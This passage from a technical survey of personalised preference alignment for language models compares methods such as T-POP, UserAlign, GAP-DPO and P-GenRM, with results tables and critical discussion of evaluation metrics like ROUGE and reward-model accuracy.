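| Qwen2 7B | 0.34; 93.1% | 0.35; 90.8% | 0.37; 90.2% | 0.50; 98.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34; 95.9% | 0.43; 97.2% | 0.56; 99.0% | 0.51; 98.3% |

The two measures give different results for simple prompting. The instruction alone barely made answers more creative by ArmoRM's scores, but GPT-4o chose those answers over the unmodified model's more than 90% of the time. On Qwen2, GPT-4o gave the prompted model a higher win rate than Amulet. A large gain on one automatic judge is therefore weak evidence that people would notice much difference.

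T-POP used 100 choices per preference but learned quickly. On one set of questions with a user who wanted concise answers, Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.39 without personalisation to 0.56 after five choices and 0.63 after ten, and ended at 0.66. Amulet scored 0.67 without any choices, which is unsurprising because one word described everything this user wanted.

Another test raises doubts about how much T-POP learns from the user's choices. Qu and colleagues reversed some of them at random. With about half reversed, the choices carry almost no information about the user, yet T-POP still scored 0.61, compared with 0.66 with correct choices and 0.45 with an untrained reward network. Roughly three quarters of the gain from training therefore remained without the user's preferences. When Poddar and colleagues did the same to VPL, its advantage over a pooled model disappeared. Something else in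 T-POP's training may raise the scores, perhaps by making answers shorter, but Qu and colleagues don't identify it.

### UserAlign with 960 people

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, which was tested with real people. For each request, UserAlign generates a pool of 20 texts or 40 images and finds the user's favourite by asking for comparisons, rather than writing a personalised answer. The utility is a weighted sum of the numbers that an existing model uses to represent each text or image (64 for texts, 512 for images), so the dimensions have no names.

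UserAlign treats every choice as free of error. If a user prefers A to B, it discards all weights under which B would be better. It then shows the current favourite next to the response that could still beat it by the most. This narrows the possible weights much faster than the usual Bradley-Terry assumption, under which any choice might be a mistake. If the choices contradict each other and no weights are left, it uses the best-fitting estimate.

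Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some played a character and others followed their own taste. The requests were for food suggestions and images, such as concept art for a video-game hero. This is the closest any of these studies comes to real people judging creative work by their own standards. The table shows how often those following their own taste preferred the selected response to the generating model's default one.

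| Selection method | Food, after 10 choices | Images, after 20 choices |
|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | 85.8% | 82.4% |
| Comparisons between random pairs | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| Random response from the pool | 43.8% | 42.3% |

The random responses usually lost to the default, so variety alone doesn't explain the high win rates. Asking people for their choices clearly helped. UserAlign's careful selection of questions helped less, and with 120 sessions per method, its three-point lead on images could easily be due to chance.

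However, the final comparison was an easy test, because participants had probably already seen the selected response and chosen it over others. The study also didn't test the response that most participants liked, which might have beaten the default for nearly everyone. UserAlign also starts again with each new request. Ten comparisons are tolerable for dinner suggestions, but few people would read a dozen short stories to get one they like.

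### The missing comparison on creativity

None of these five studies compares a utility-based method with both DPO and reward-model RLHF on creativity. The next table shows how close each one comes.

| Method | Tested on creativity | Compared with RLHF | Compared with DPO | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | No, but on a witty style | Yes, pooled | No | GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers |
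| UC-MOA | No, but on humour | Multi-objective version only | No | Reward models and 12 volunteers |
| Amulet | Yes | No | No | Reward model and GPT-4o |
| T-POP | Yes | No | No | Reward model and language models |
| UserAlign | Concept art, without a creativity score | No | No | 960 participants |

Amulet and T-POP start from chat models that already had general training, but a DPO or RLHF baseline would need further training on the same creative preferences. Other experiments cover parts of this comparison. Ismayilzada and colleagues' CrPO beat plain DPO on creativity in a small blind study, but it has no information about the user. FaST was compared with both DPO and PPO trained on the same simulated user's choices, but the tasks were game characters' actions and explanations.

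A direct test would give all three methods the same readers' creative choices, then have those readers judge new texts without knowing which method wrote them. The readers would all need to want creative writing but disagree about what counts as creative. They would also need to judge a text that the same method wrote for someone else, a control missing from the FSPO and PReF studies. If readers liked that text as much as the one written for them, the method would have learned only to be creative in general, which a well-trained pooled model can do as well.

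## GAP-DPO: choosing DPO's training pairs by a user's utility

Jin and colleagues come closest to directly testing ordinary DPO against a version guided by an explicit utility. Their method, GAP-DPO (Geometry-Aligned Preference DPO), keeps DPO's loss and changes only the training pairs, which it chooses by scoring how well each response suits the user. It clearly outscored ordinary DPO on four writing tasks, which covered abstracts, headlines and reviews but not stories or poems. The study did not include reward-model RLHF.

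### Making pairs from single texts

When a user's data contain only one text per prompt, such as a product review, researchers have to make the pairs themselves. In the own-text set-up, the user's text is the preferred response and a model's sample is the rejected one. CoPE, the method of Bu and colleagues, uses the sample with the lowest implicit reward as the rejected response.

DICE (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*) uses the model's own samples for both the chosen and rejected responses. The model writes several responses to a prompt. The one with the highest implicit reward becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response.

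An implicit reward only measures how much more likely training has made a response. Ranking a pair by this reward can favour the response that suits a particular user less, and DPO's loss will then fall while the model's responses become less suited to that user. Jin and colleagues call this personalisation divergence.

### How one DPO step changes a user's utility

Let q(y) be the utility of response y to the user, and f the average utility of the policy's responses. For a pair with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of their log-probabilities, the directions in which a change to the model's parameters raises each one fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction

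βσ(−z)(g⁺ − g⁻)

where z is the model's current margin, the implicit reward of y⁺ minus that of y⁻. Jin and colleagues estimate the direction that raises f fastest from the same two responses, as q⁺g⁺ + q⁻g⁻. This leaves out weights that correct for drawing the responses from an earlier version of the policy, which are close to 1 if the policy has changed little. Multiplying the two directions together gives the estimated effect of a small step on utility:

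δf ≈ βσ(−z)[q⁺(‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻) − q⁻(‖g⁻‖² − g⁺·g⁻)]

Computing these gradients for every candidate pair would cost too much. Jin and colleagues therefore assume that the two gradients are about equally long, with squared length C, and nearly perpendicular, so that g⁺·g⁻ is close to zero. The formula then shrinks to

δf ≈ Cβσ(−z)(q⁺ − q⁻)

A step lowers the user's utility if the response marked as chosen is worth less to the user than the rejected one. Otherwise the step raises it, and does so most when the utility gap is large and the model ranks the pair wrongly or is unsure about it. Because C and β are the same for every pair, the best pair has the largest σ(−z) · (q⁺ − q⁻).

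The two studies that Jin and colleagues cite for the simplification give it mixed support. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes similar assumptions mainly for simplicity, though it argues that random directions in a large model are nearly perpendicular. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gradients overlap more when the two responses share more words, and that the rejected response's gradient is often larger.

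Overlap by itself would only weaken the effect. If both gradients have squared length C, the bracket becomes (C − g⁺·g⁻)(q⁺ − q⁻), which still has the sign of the utility gap. Unequal lengths can reverse that sign. With squared lengths of 1 and 4, no overlap, and utilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the bracket is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, even though the preferred response has the higher utility. Subtracting 0.2 from every utility leaves the user's preferences unchanged but turns the −0.3 into +0.3, so an estimate from two responses is crude in such cases. Jin and colleagues don't claim that every selected pair will raise utility.

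### The three steps

GAP-DPO starts from a model that supervised fine-tuning has already adapted to the task, using the users' own texts. It then works as follows:

1. The model writes ten responses to each training prompt, and the system scores each one's utility.
2. For every possible pair of responses, the system multiplies the utility gap by σ(−z). It keeps the pair with the largest product.
3. Ordinary DPO trains the model on the selected pairs, going through them five times.

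Suppose the model has written three drafts of a review:

| Draft | Utility | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 |

DICE would mark C as chosen and B as rejected, which would train the model towards the draft that suits the user least. The utility gap alone would select the pair with A chosen and C rejected. For that pair, z is −0.2 and the full rule gives 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165. With B chosen and C rejected, z is −2 and the rule gives 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176. GAP-DPO therefore selects B over C, which is DICE's pair with the labels reversed, because the model's larger error on that pair outweighs its smaller utility gap.

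The margin z has to come from a model that has already moved away from the reference model, because before DPO begins every margin is zero and σ(−z) is ½ for all pairs. Jin and colleagues take z from "a past or auxiliary model" but don't specify which. They also tested a simpler version that uses only the utility gap, which means pairing the best of the ten responses with the worst.

Drawing new responses after each pass through the data brought no clear benefit, so the method normally selects its pairs once.

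### ROUGE scores on four writing tasks

Jin and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B and, for each task, 50 users with long histories. They trained on the earliest 80% of each user's texts and tested on the latest 10%. The abstracts and product reviews come from LongLaMP, a benchmark Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) built from texts people had written for their own purposes. The headlines come from LaMP, an earlier benchmark of shorter tasks. The fourth task uses Amazon book reviews.

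The utility was ROUGE overlap with the text the user had written for the prompt. The next table gives test scores on ROUGE-1, which counts the individual words that two texts share.

| Method | Chosen and rejected responses | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Amazon Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| The same, plus an adapter per user | None | 0.375 | 0.460 | 0.227 | 0.339 |
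| DPO | User's text; base model's sample | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| CoPE's pairs | User's text; sample with lowest implicit reward | 0.236 | 0.392 | 0.112 | 0.341 |
| DICE's pairs | Samples with highest and lowest implicit reward | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| Utility gap only | Samples with highest and lowest utility | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| GAP-DPO | Samples with largest gap × σ(−z) | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

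Most of the benefit comes from the utility gap. Adding σ(−z) raised the headline score by 0.013 and the others by 0.003 or less.

DPO started from the supervised model, so it made that model worse on three of the tasks. The exception was Amazon Books, where DPO beat supervised fine-tuning and had the best score of any method on METEOR, another overlap measure (0.314, against 0.299 for GAP-DPO). METEOR also counts synonyms and favours texts that cover more of the user's words, even if they add many others. *PLUME* (2026) gives its core formula as 10PR/(R + 9P), where P is the share of the model's words that match the user's text and R is the share of the user's words that the model reproduces. A text with P = 0.3 and R = 0.5 scores 0.47, while one with the figures swapped scores 0.31. DPO may therefore lead on METEOR only because it wrote longer reviews.

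GAP-DPO trains one model for all 50 users and personalises its output by retrieving each user's earlier texts and putting them in the prompt. When Jin and colleagues trained an adapter for each user instead, GAP-DPO's score fell to 0.391 on abstracts and 0.242 on headlines. They suggest that each user has too little data for separate preference training.

### Word overlap as a stand-in for taste

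GAP-DPO selects its training pairs by ROUGE, which is also the test metric. None of the competing methods had pairs chosen by that metric, so some advantage for GAP-DPO was to be expected. The test texts are new, so the model can't have memorised them.

Overlap with one text is also a narrow measure of what a user values. Suppose the user wrote "The waves rose higher than the mast". "The waves were higher than the house" contains five of those seven words, while "Water climbed past the top of the mast" contains only three, although it is closer in meaning. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) notes that such measures assume a single correct text.

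ROUGE detects personal style only weakly. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) had a language model write two texts for the same request, one with a sample of the author's work and one without. ROUGE-1 scored the personalised version as closer to the author's real text 61% of the time and METEOR 55%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1, the strongest judge, picked the personalised version 68% of the time. A text can also get a higher ROUGE score because the model guessed the content better, for example by naming the method that a paper actually used.

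No person judged any of GAP-DPO's texts, and the users cannot be contacted to judge them. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) gives the same reason for treating evaluations on such datasets with caution. Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5 to score abstracts for five papers from 0 to 10. For closeness to the real abstract, GAP-DPO averaged 8.4, supervised fine-tuning 6.6, DICE's pairs 5.2 and DPO 3.4. DICE ranked below supervised fine-tuning by GPT-5's scores but above it by ROUGE-1, and five abstracts are too few to settle which ranking is right.

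The study didn't measure creativity either. The method could use a different utility, such as a creativity score or the weights that PReF learns from a user's choices, but Jin and colleagues tested only ROUGE. Such a utility could also score responses to prompts for which the user hasn't already written a text, which ROUGE can't do.

The study also does not show how much of the gain comes from tailoring responses to the individual user. Like the FSPO and PReF studies, it lacks a control that uses another user's data, which here would mean putting another user's history in the prompt.

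### Why ordinary DPO did so badly

In the DPO baseline's pairs, the chosen and rejected texts were easy to tell apart. The chosen text was a person's real writing, which the model had already trained on, and the rejected text came from the base model without fine-tuning. DPO can therefore widen the margin between them without learning anything about the user's style.

The resulting model wrote badly. When asked for the abstract of a paper on detecting image features, it produced a barely coherent text about "Scene Generalization" that was more than twice as long as the real abstract. GPT-5 rated the writing quality of DPO's five abstracts at an average of 2.8 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for supervised fine-tuning and 7.8 for GAP-DPO. DPO scored 0.249 on abstracts here, while the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.351 in the LongLaMP study with no further training and no information about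 the user. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the LongLaMP study tested different users and included keywords in the prompt.

GAP-DPO's formula doesn't explain this failure. The user's text overlaps perfectly with itself, so its utility is 1, and the baseline's pairs have the largest utility gaps. The formula therefore predicts that training on them will help, at least until the margins become large. But it assumes that the model wrote both responses, and it leaves out differences in gradient length, which can make DPO lower the probability of both texts in favour of worse ones.

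The pairs still look like the main problem, because GAP-DPO does well with the same loss. Jin and colleagues compared DPO with four alternative losses on film and music reviews. DPO had the highest ROUGE-1 on both, and IPO, the variant that FSPO mostly used, had the lowest.

Like the utility-gap version, DICE trains on pairs of the model's own samples, but it ranks them without using the user's text. On abstracts, DICE's pairs account for 0.168 of the utility-gap version's 0.199-point gain over DPO, or 84%, and on product reviews they account for 81%. Most of the improvement on these tasks therefore came without the utility. DICE accounts for only 36% of the gain on headlines and 15% on Amazon Books, so the utility mattered more there.

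DICE might have done even better with its original length penalty, which Jin and colleagues left out. Chen, Liu and colleagues had found that without the penalty, the chosen responses averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

Harder pairs also helped ordinary DPO. On Amazon Books, Jin and colleagues replaced the model-written rejected texts with other users' real reviews, so that DPO could no longer succeed by telling human writing from a model's. DPO's ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.332 to 0.360, and GAP-DPO's lead shrank from 0.054 to 0.015 when both methods used these reviews. In the same table, supervised fine-tuning with an adapter per user scores 0.365, against 0.339 in the main results. That method uses no rejected texts, so replacing them should not have affected its score. Jin and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is larger than GAP-DPO's remaining lead over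 DPO.

The training settings may also have contributed. Bu and colleagues also trained with DPO using users' own texts as preferred over a model's samples, and their ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.378 to 0.386 on abstracts and stayed at 0.203 on headlines. They used Mistral 7B with an adapter for each user, one tenth of Jin and colleagues' learning rate, and one or two passes through the data instead of five. With similar settings, the DPO baseline in the GAP-DPO study might have stayed close to the supervised model it started from.

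## Eight methods compared, and whether better reward scores give better answers

Most of the results so far come from each method's inventors, who also chose the data, baselines and measure of success. Two independent evaluations tested several methods under the same conditions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured how well eight methods predict users' choices. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, asked whether the methods that predict choices well also produce better text.

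### How much the users disagree

Dong and colleagues used three datasets. P-SOUPS contains the simulated choices that Jang and colleagues generated for Personalized Soups. TL;DR contains real choices between summaries of Reddit posts, made by the five labellers who made the most choices. The third dataset comes from *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) and contains eight language models' answers to 10,402 open-ended prompts, scored by ten existing reward models. *PersonalLLM* defines a simulated user's utility as a randomly weighted sum of these scores, but Dong and colleagues treated each of eight reward models as a user.

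| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs on which at least 30% of users dissent | How often each user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6, simulated | Nearly 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8, simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5, real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Users in P-SOUPS disagree on almost every pair because Jang and colleagues built the dataset from opposed preferences. At least one user dissents on 87% of pairs in PersonalLLM and 49% in TL;DR, but part of that gap arises because PersonalLLM has eight users and TL;DR has five. If every user independently dissented on 15% of pairs, five users would show some disagreement on 56% of pairs and eight users on 73%. One PersonalLLM user also disagrees with the majority on two thirds of pairs, which accounts for much of the 87%. Splits in which at least 30% of users dissent are more common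 in TL;DR, although reaching that threshold takes two dissenters there and three in PersonalLLM.

Simulated users always give the same answer to the same question. Nobody measured whether the TL;DR labellers would, so some of the disagreement between them may come from individual labellers answering inconsistently.

PersonalLLM's users are more varied than users created by telling a model to play different people. A majority of the PersonalLLM users preferred the same answer on only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% for users based on written personas. PersonalLLM's users also disagreed more about prompts with words like "imagine" or "poem" than about questions beginning with "who" or "when". But Zollo and colleagues don't claim that these users behave like real people. Reward models differ because of their training data and design, and those differences needn't resemble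 differences in human taste.

### Which methods predicted choices best

The next table gives average accuracy on new choices by the same users, with the largest training set for each dataset (50,000, 100,000 and 35,000 pairs).

| Method | How it uses the choices | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | No further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Pooled reward model | Combines everyone's choices | 49% | 74% | 64% |
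| User ID in the prompt | One model reads the ID as text | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Retrieved examples | A language model reads three of the user's most relevant choices | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| GPO | A small network learns to predict users' choices from a few examples | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| VPL | An encoder turns choices into a vector | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| One model per user | Each model trains on one user's choices | 80% | 86% | 62% |
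| Personalised reward model | One model learns an embedding for each user, as in P-DPO | 86% | 88% | 68% |

Dong and colleagues report that the methods differ by up to 36 points where users strongly disagree. On P-SOUPS, the pooled model learned nothing useful because the users' choices cancelled out.

Training a separate reward model for each user was the second-best method on both simulated datasets. Sharing data through the personalised reward model added at most six points, and helped only when there was plenty of data. With 1,000 training pairs on P-SOUPS, the separate models scored 74% and the personalised model 55%. With 10,000 pairs, the personalised model led by 83% to 79%. When users contradict each other this often, one model may need many examples to distinguish them, even though sharing ought to help most when data are scarce.

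On TL;DR, the personalised model beat the pooled one by only four points, and the existing reward model did slightly better than the pooled one without any training. Dong and colleagues attribute this to how little the labellers disagree. But always predicting the majority's choice would be right 81% to 87% of the time for each labeller. These figures are somewhat inflated because the labeller's own vote counts towards the majority, but the best model's 68% is still well below them. Learning the labellers' shared taste better could therefore improve predictions on TL;DR more than personalisation has so far.

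### The minority user and the newcomer

Average accuracy does not show how well each method predicts the choices of the PersonalLLM user who agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model was right about 35% of this user's choices, which is worse than guessing. The personalised reward model had the best average accuracy but scored 57% for this user, while a separate model trained only on this user's data scored 71%. GPO did better still, with 81%, but scored below 50% for two other users.

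VPL's accuracy matched the pooled model's to two decimal places for all eight users. This would be expected if the reward model was not using the user's vector, the failure Kim and Kim found when they retested VPL.

Dong and colleagues also tested new PersonalLLM users who supplied 30, 100 or 300 pairs.

| Method | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, unchanged | 74% | 74% | 74% |
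| Model of the most similar known user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model, fine-tuned on the new user's pairs | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

A separate model trained on the full dataset scored 85%, which GPO matched with 100 pairs. Fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's pairs made it slightly worse. GPO's advantage supports the idea behind FSPO, which also trains across many users so that it can learn from a few examples. But GPO scored only 59% on TL;DR, the one dataset with real people, even for users it was trained on.

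### The cost to safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues then checked whether fine-tuning damaged a reward model's existing abilities. They used RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores a good answer above a bad one, such as a correct solution above a wrong one.

| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% |
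| P-SOUPS, one per user | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| PersonalLLM, one per user | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% | 95% |
| TL;DR, one per user | 93% | 84% | 97% |

They report losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning and call this a "personalization tax". The name is misleading, because the pooled models lost more than the personal ones on every dataset. On P-SOUPS, the personal models lost 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, while the pooled model lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning. The damage seems to come from fine-tuning on these choices, whether or not they are separated by person.

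A likely reason is that P-SOUPS users choose answers by tone, difficulty and length. Their choices don't reward the model for telling a correct proof from a wrong one, so training can overwrite that ability. Contradictory labels probably increase the loss for a pooled model. Developers could probably limit it by mixing safety and reasoning examples into the training data. RewardBench tests only how a model scores answers, and Dong and colleagues trained no policy, so it is unclear how much less safe the answers of a policy trained with these reward models would be.

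Two of the three datasets are simulated, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. On the third, which used real labellers, personalisation brought the smallest gain of the three and the separate models showed no loss.

### From scoring a pair to steering a text

A reward model is useful only if it improves what the language model writes. Rezk and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning for every user would take too much computation, so they tested reward-guided decoding, which steers a frozen language model token by token, much as T-POP does. Each candidate token's score is its log-probability plus the user's reward weighted by λ. This is harder for the reward model than its usual task, because it has to score unfinished text after being trained on choices between finished responses.

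To calculate policy accuracy, Rezk and colleagues add up this combined score over all the tokens of each response, then count how often the response the user preferred in a held-out pair has the higher total. Suppose a user prefers the vivid description of the storm, and the reward model correctly gives it 2 points more than the plain one. If the language model's log-probability for the vivid text is lower by 5, then with λ = 1 its total is lower by 3, and the pair counts as an error. With λ = 3, its total is higher by 1, and the pair counts as correct.

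On a version of TL;DR in which each user has one of two opposite styles, LoRe's reward model predicted 82.6% of choices and its policy accuracy was about 81%. With a language model of 1.7 billion parameters, every other reward model that Rezk and colleagues tested, including the pooled one, had lower policy accuracy than the language model did without any reward (64.6%). Text length may explain part of that shortfall, because the unguided score is an average per token and the guided score is a sum, which favours shorter texts.

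Across methods, reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy were only weakly related. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.08 and 0.31 on TL;DR and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. A τ of 0.08 means that the method with the more accurate reward model also had the higher policy accuracy in 54% of pairs of methods. These estimates are rough because each covers only eight or nine methods.

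On the real choices in PRISM, no personalised reward model beat the pooled one. The pooled model correctly predicted 64.5% of all test choices by new users, compared with 62.7% for PReF, the best personalised method. In policy accuracy, the pooled model scored 64.5% and VPL scored between 63.8% and 66.4%, depending on the size of the language model. No other personalised method scored above 61%. The policy figures use one pair from each of 139 people, which is too few to tell VPL and the pooled model apart.

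Rezk and colleagues also report that LoRe's published code doesn't reproduce its PRISM results because of data preparation errors. That may explain why LoRe's lead disappeared when Cai and colleagues reran it. Rezk and colleagues' own setup may have disadvantaged the methods, however. They used small reward models, with half a billion parameters for PRISM, had to alter PReF so that it could score single responses, and trained LoRe without the existing reward model it normally builds on.

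### Pref-LaMP: titles that researchers really wrote

Even high policy accuracy shows only that a system ranks existing texts well. To test how well systems write new text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. In each preference pair, the researcher's own title is the preferred response and the title of a paper on a similar topic is the rejected one. The system then writes a title for a new abstract, and the test measures how close that title is to the real one.

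The rejected titles were first written by a language model, but even a simple classifier could identify them as machine-written. The same weakness made own-text pairs poor training data in the GAP-DPO study. Human titles fixed this, but the rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a model can often find the right one by matching it to the abstract, without any information about the author's style. The pooled reward model's 85% accuracy is therefore unsurprising.

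The next table shows results for new users with a 7-billion-parameter language model, including ROUGE-1 overlap with the real title.

| Method | Accuracy on pairs | ROUGE-1 of new titles |
|---|---|---|
| No reward and no examples | – | 0.455 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 0.460 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 0.460 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 0.458 |
| LoRe with alternating training | 85.0% | 0.411 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 0.376 |
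| Random examples of the user's choices in the prompt | – | 0.474 |
| Most relevant examples in the prompt | – | 0.489 |

Accuracy on pairs barely predicts title quality. LoRe and PReF differ by 14 points in accuracy but only 0.002 in ROUGE. Of two versions of LoRe, the more accurate one wrote worse titles, though results varied a lot between runs. Across all methods and model sizes, neither reward-model accuracy nor policy accuracy correlated positively with ROUGE-1.

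LoRe and the pooled reward model also score nearly the same at every model size. The two rewards either steered the language model towards similar titles or barely steered it. In both cases, the personal part of LoRe's reward made no visible difference.

For models of 3 billion parameters or more, putting eight of a user's past choices in the prompt worked better than any published method. With the 7-billion-parameter model, relevant examples beat the best reward model by about 0.03. Examples didn't help smaller models much. The half-billion-parameter model scored 0.400 with relevant examples, 0.403 with no examples and 0.414 with the pooled reward model.

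Dong and colleagues had found that examples in the prompt didn't help a Llama 2 model predict which response a user would choose. But Rezk and colleagues instead asked newer Qwen2.5 models to write a title, which the models can do partly by imitating the titles in the prompt. Examples from papers on related topics also supply vocabulary and show what an academic title looks like, so another author's titles might have helped nearly as much.

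With the smallest model, P-DPO raised ROUGE-1 only from 0.403 to 0.407, despite a policy accuracy of 77.6%. Rezk and colleagues repeat the P-DPO scores beside the larger models, so their results don't show how it would perform at those sizes. They didn't test ordinary DPO.

The pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 had risen by only 0.005 for the largest model. The common practice of measuring win rates with the same reward model that guided the text is therefore close to meaningless.

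### A harder test for reward models

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs of answers to test whether reward models recognise what a particular user needs. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset based on a question-and-answer website, where users explained in detail what they were looking for. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's criteria and one written to ignore them. Human raters gave the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria, and the second about 1.5. The answers that ignored the criteria also scored somewhat lower for general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 against about 4.9.

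Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 72% to 76% depending on the topic, but it may have had an advantage because it had written the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% to 74%, and GPT-5.1 scored 65% to 71%. Newer models could do better.

In the main test, the models received no information about the user, so these scores don't measure how well they use it. They could only guess which answer most people would find more useful, which was often the personalised answer too. When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's criteria, it scored 98% to 99%. The difficulty is therefore in working out what a user wants, rather than in recognising an answer that fits.

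Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. When another model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria, accuracy returned to its original level and often rose slightly above it.

Ma, Gao and colleagues also trained personalised reward models on choices from another dataset. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a plain Bradley-Terry model without user information scored 69% to 71%, ahead of GPO, VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe, with or without the user's profile. With 8 billion parameters, it scored only 58% to 61%, below VPL and GPO. The benchmark has only one question per user and no record of that user's choices, so VPL and PAL used a written profile instead of the past choices they were designed to use.

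The benchmark's accuracy scores are also a poor guide to the quality of generated text. Ma, Gao and colleagues used six reward models to select the best of 16 answers and to train policies with PPO. The rank correlations between the reward models' accuracy and the quality of the resulting text were 0.26 and 0.37, which could easily be chance with six models. The least accurate reward model led to the second-best text in both tests. They switched off the KL penalty for PPO, and two of the six policies ended up worse than the untrained model.

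### P-GenRM: reasoning about the user before scoring

P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a language model that tries to work out what a user wants by reading three of their past choices and writing a description of them. It then writes weighted criteria for the current question and scores the responses against them. When one PRISM participant asked for music, the criteria gave weight to concrete suggestions, accuracy and some creativity. When the same person asked about moral responsibility, the criteria included openness to different philosophical views. The weights can therefore change from one question to the next, whereas PReF gives each user one fixed set.

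The training has three stages. First, the model imitates analyses by OpenAI's o3 that led to the right choice. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for predicting the user's choice correctly and for criteria that cover the user's stated preferences. The last stage gradually adds harder pairs. At test time, the system can average several analyses of the user with analyses based on similar users.

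The next table shows how accurately reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B predict real people's choices. The Chatbot Arena data come from a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers. Both datasets include only users and questions that seemed suitable for personalisation.

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| GPO | 57.9% | 57.3% |
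| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| SynthesizeMe, with fine-tuning | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 analyses of the user and 8 of similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 analyses of similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 points on PRISM. With averaging, those margins grew to 8.7 and 4.8 points. GPO, VPL and PAL all did worse than the pooled model.

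The last row is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a system with someone else's data. P-GenRM lost its advantage over the pooled model when the user's own choices were replaced with those of users with similar tastes. This is good evidence that its gain depends on the user's own choices. P-GenRM also needs enough of them. On Chatbot Arena, it scored 59.8% with one past choice and 64.6% with two, both below the pooled model.

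Zhang, Lin and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with P-GenRM's judgements. Three language models rated how well the answers suited each user on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 2.95 to 3.32 with DPO and 3.35 with GRPO, above the 3.16 of the 70-billion-parameter version without this training. However, the researchers didn't train a policy on judgements pooled across users for comparison. In the FSPO study, pooled training alone greatly improved a model's answers for simulated users, so part of the gain here may also come from generally better answers rather than personalisation.

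### Picking the best of many texts

A reward model can also improve text by selecting the best of several drafts, which avoids scoring unfinished sentences. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) generated 64 drafts per prompt for nine datasets of headlines, answers, explanations and other short texts. Always choosing the draft closest to the user's own text by ROUGE-L gives the largest possible gain. Four general reward models, given the user's profile, achieved at most 23% of that gain, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets.

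The reward models had the capacity to do better but had been trained for the wrong objective. When Ma, Zhang and Zhao fine-tuned one of them to predict ROUGE-L, it outperformed everything else they tried on these datasets. A much smaller network, which takes as input the language model's internal representation of the profile and the draft, also beat all four general reward models. Both are in effect pooled baselines with a profile, since they were trained on all users' texts together. Some of their gain may come from learning how people write in general.

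Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, compare pooled and personal reward models more directly. Both types learned to predict the ROUGE scores of drafts and then chose among up to 30 new ones, on five tasks that included titles, abstracts and product reviews. The expected quality of the selected draft is approximately

μ + ρ · σ · c · √(ln N)

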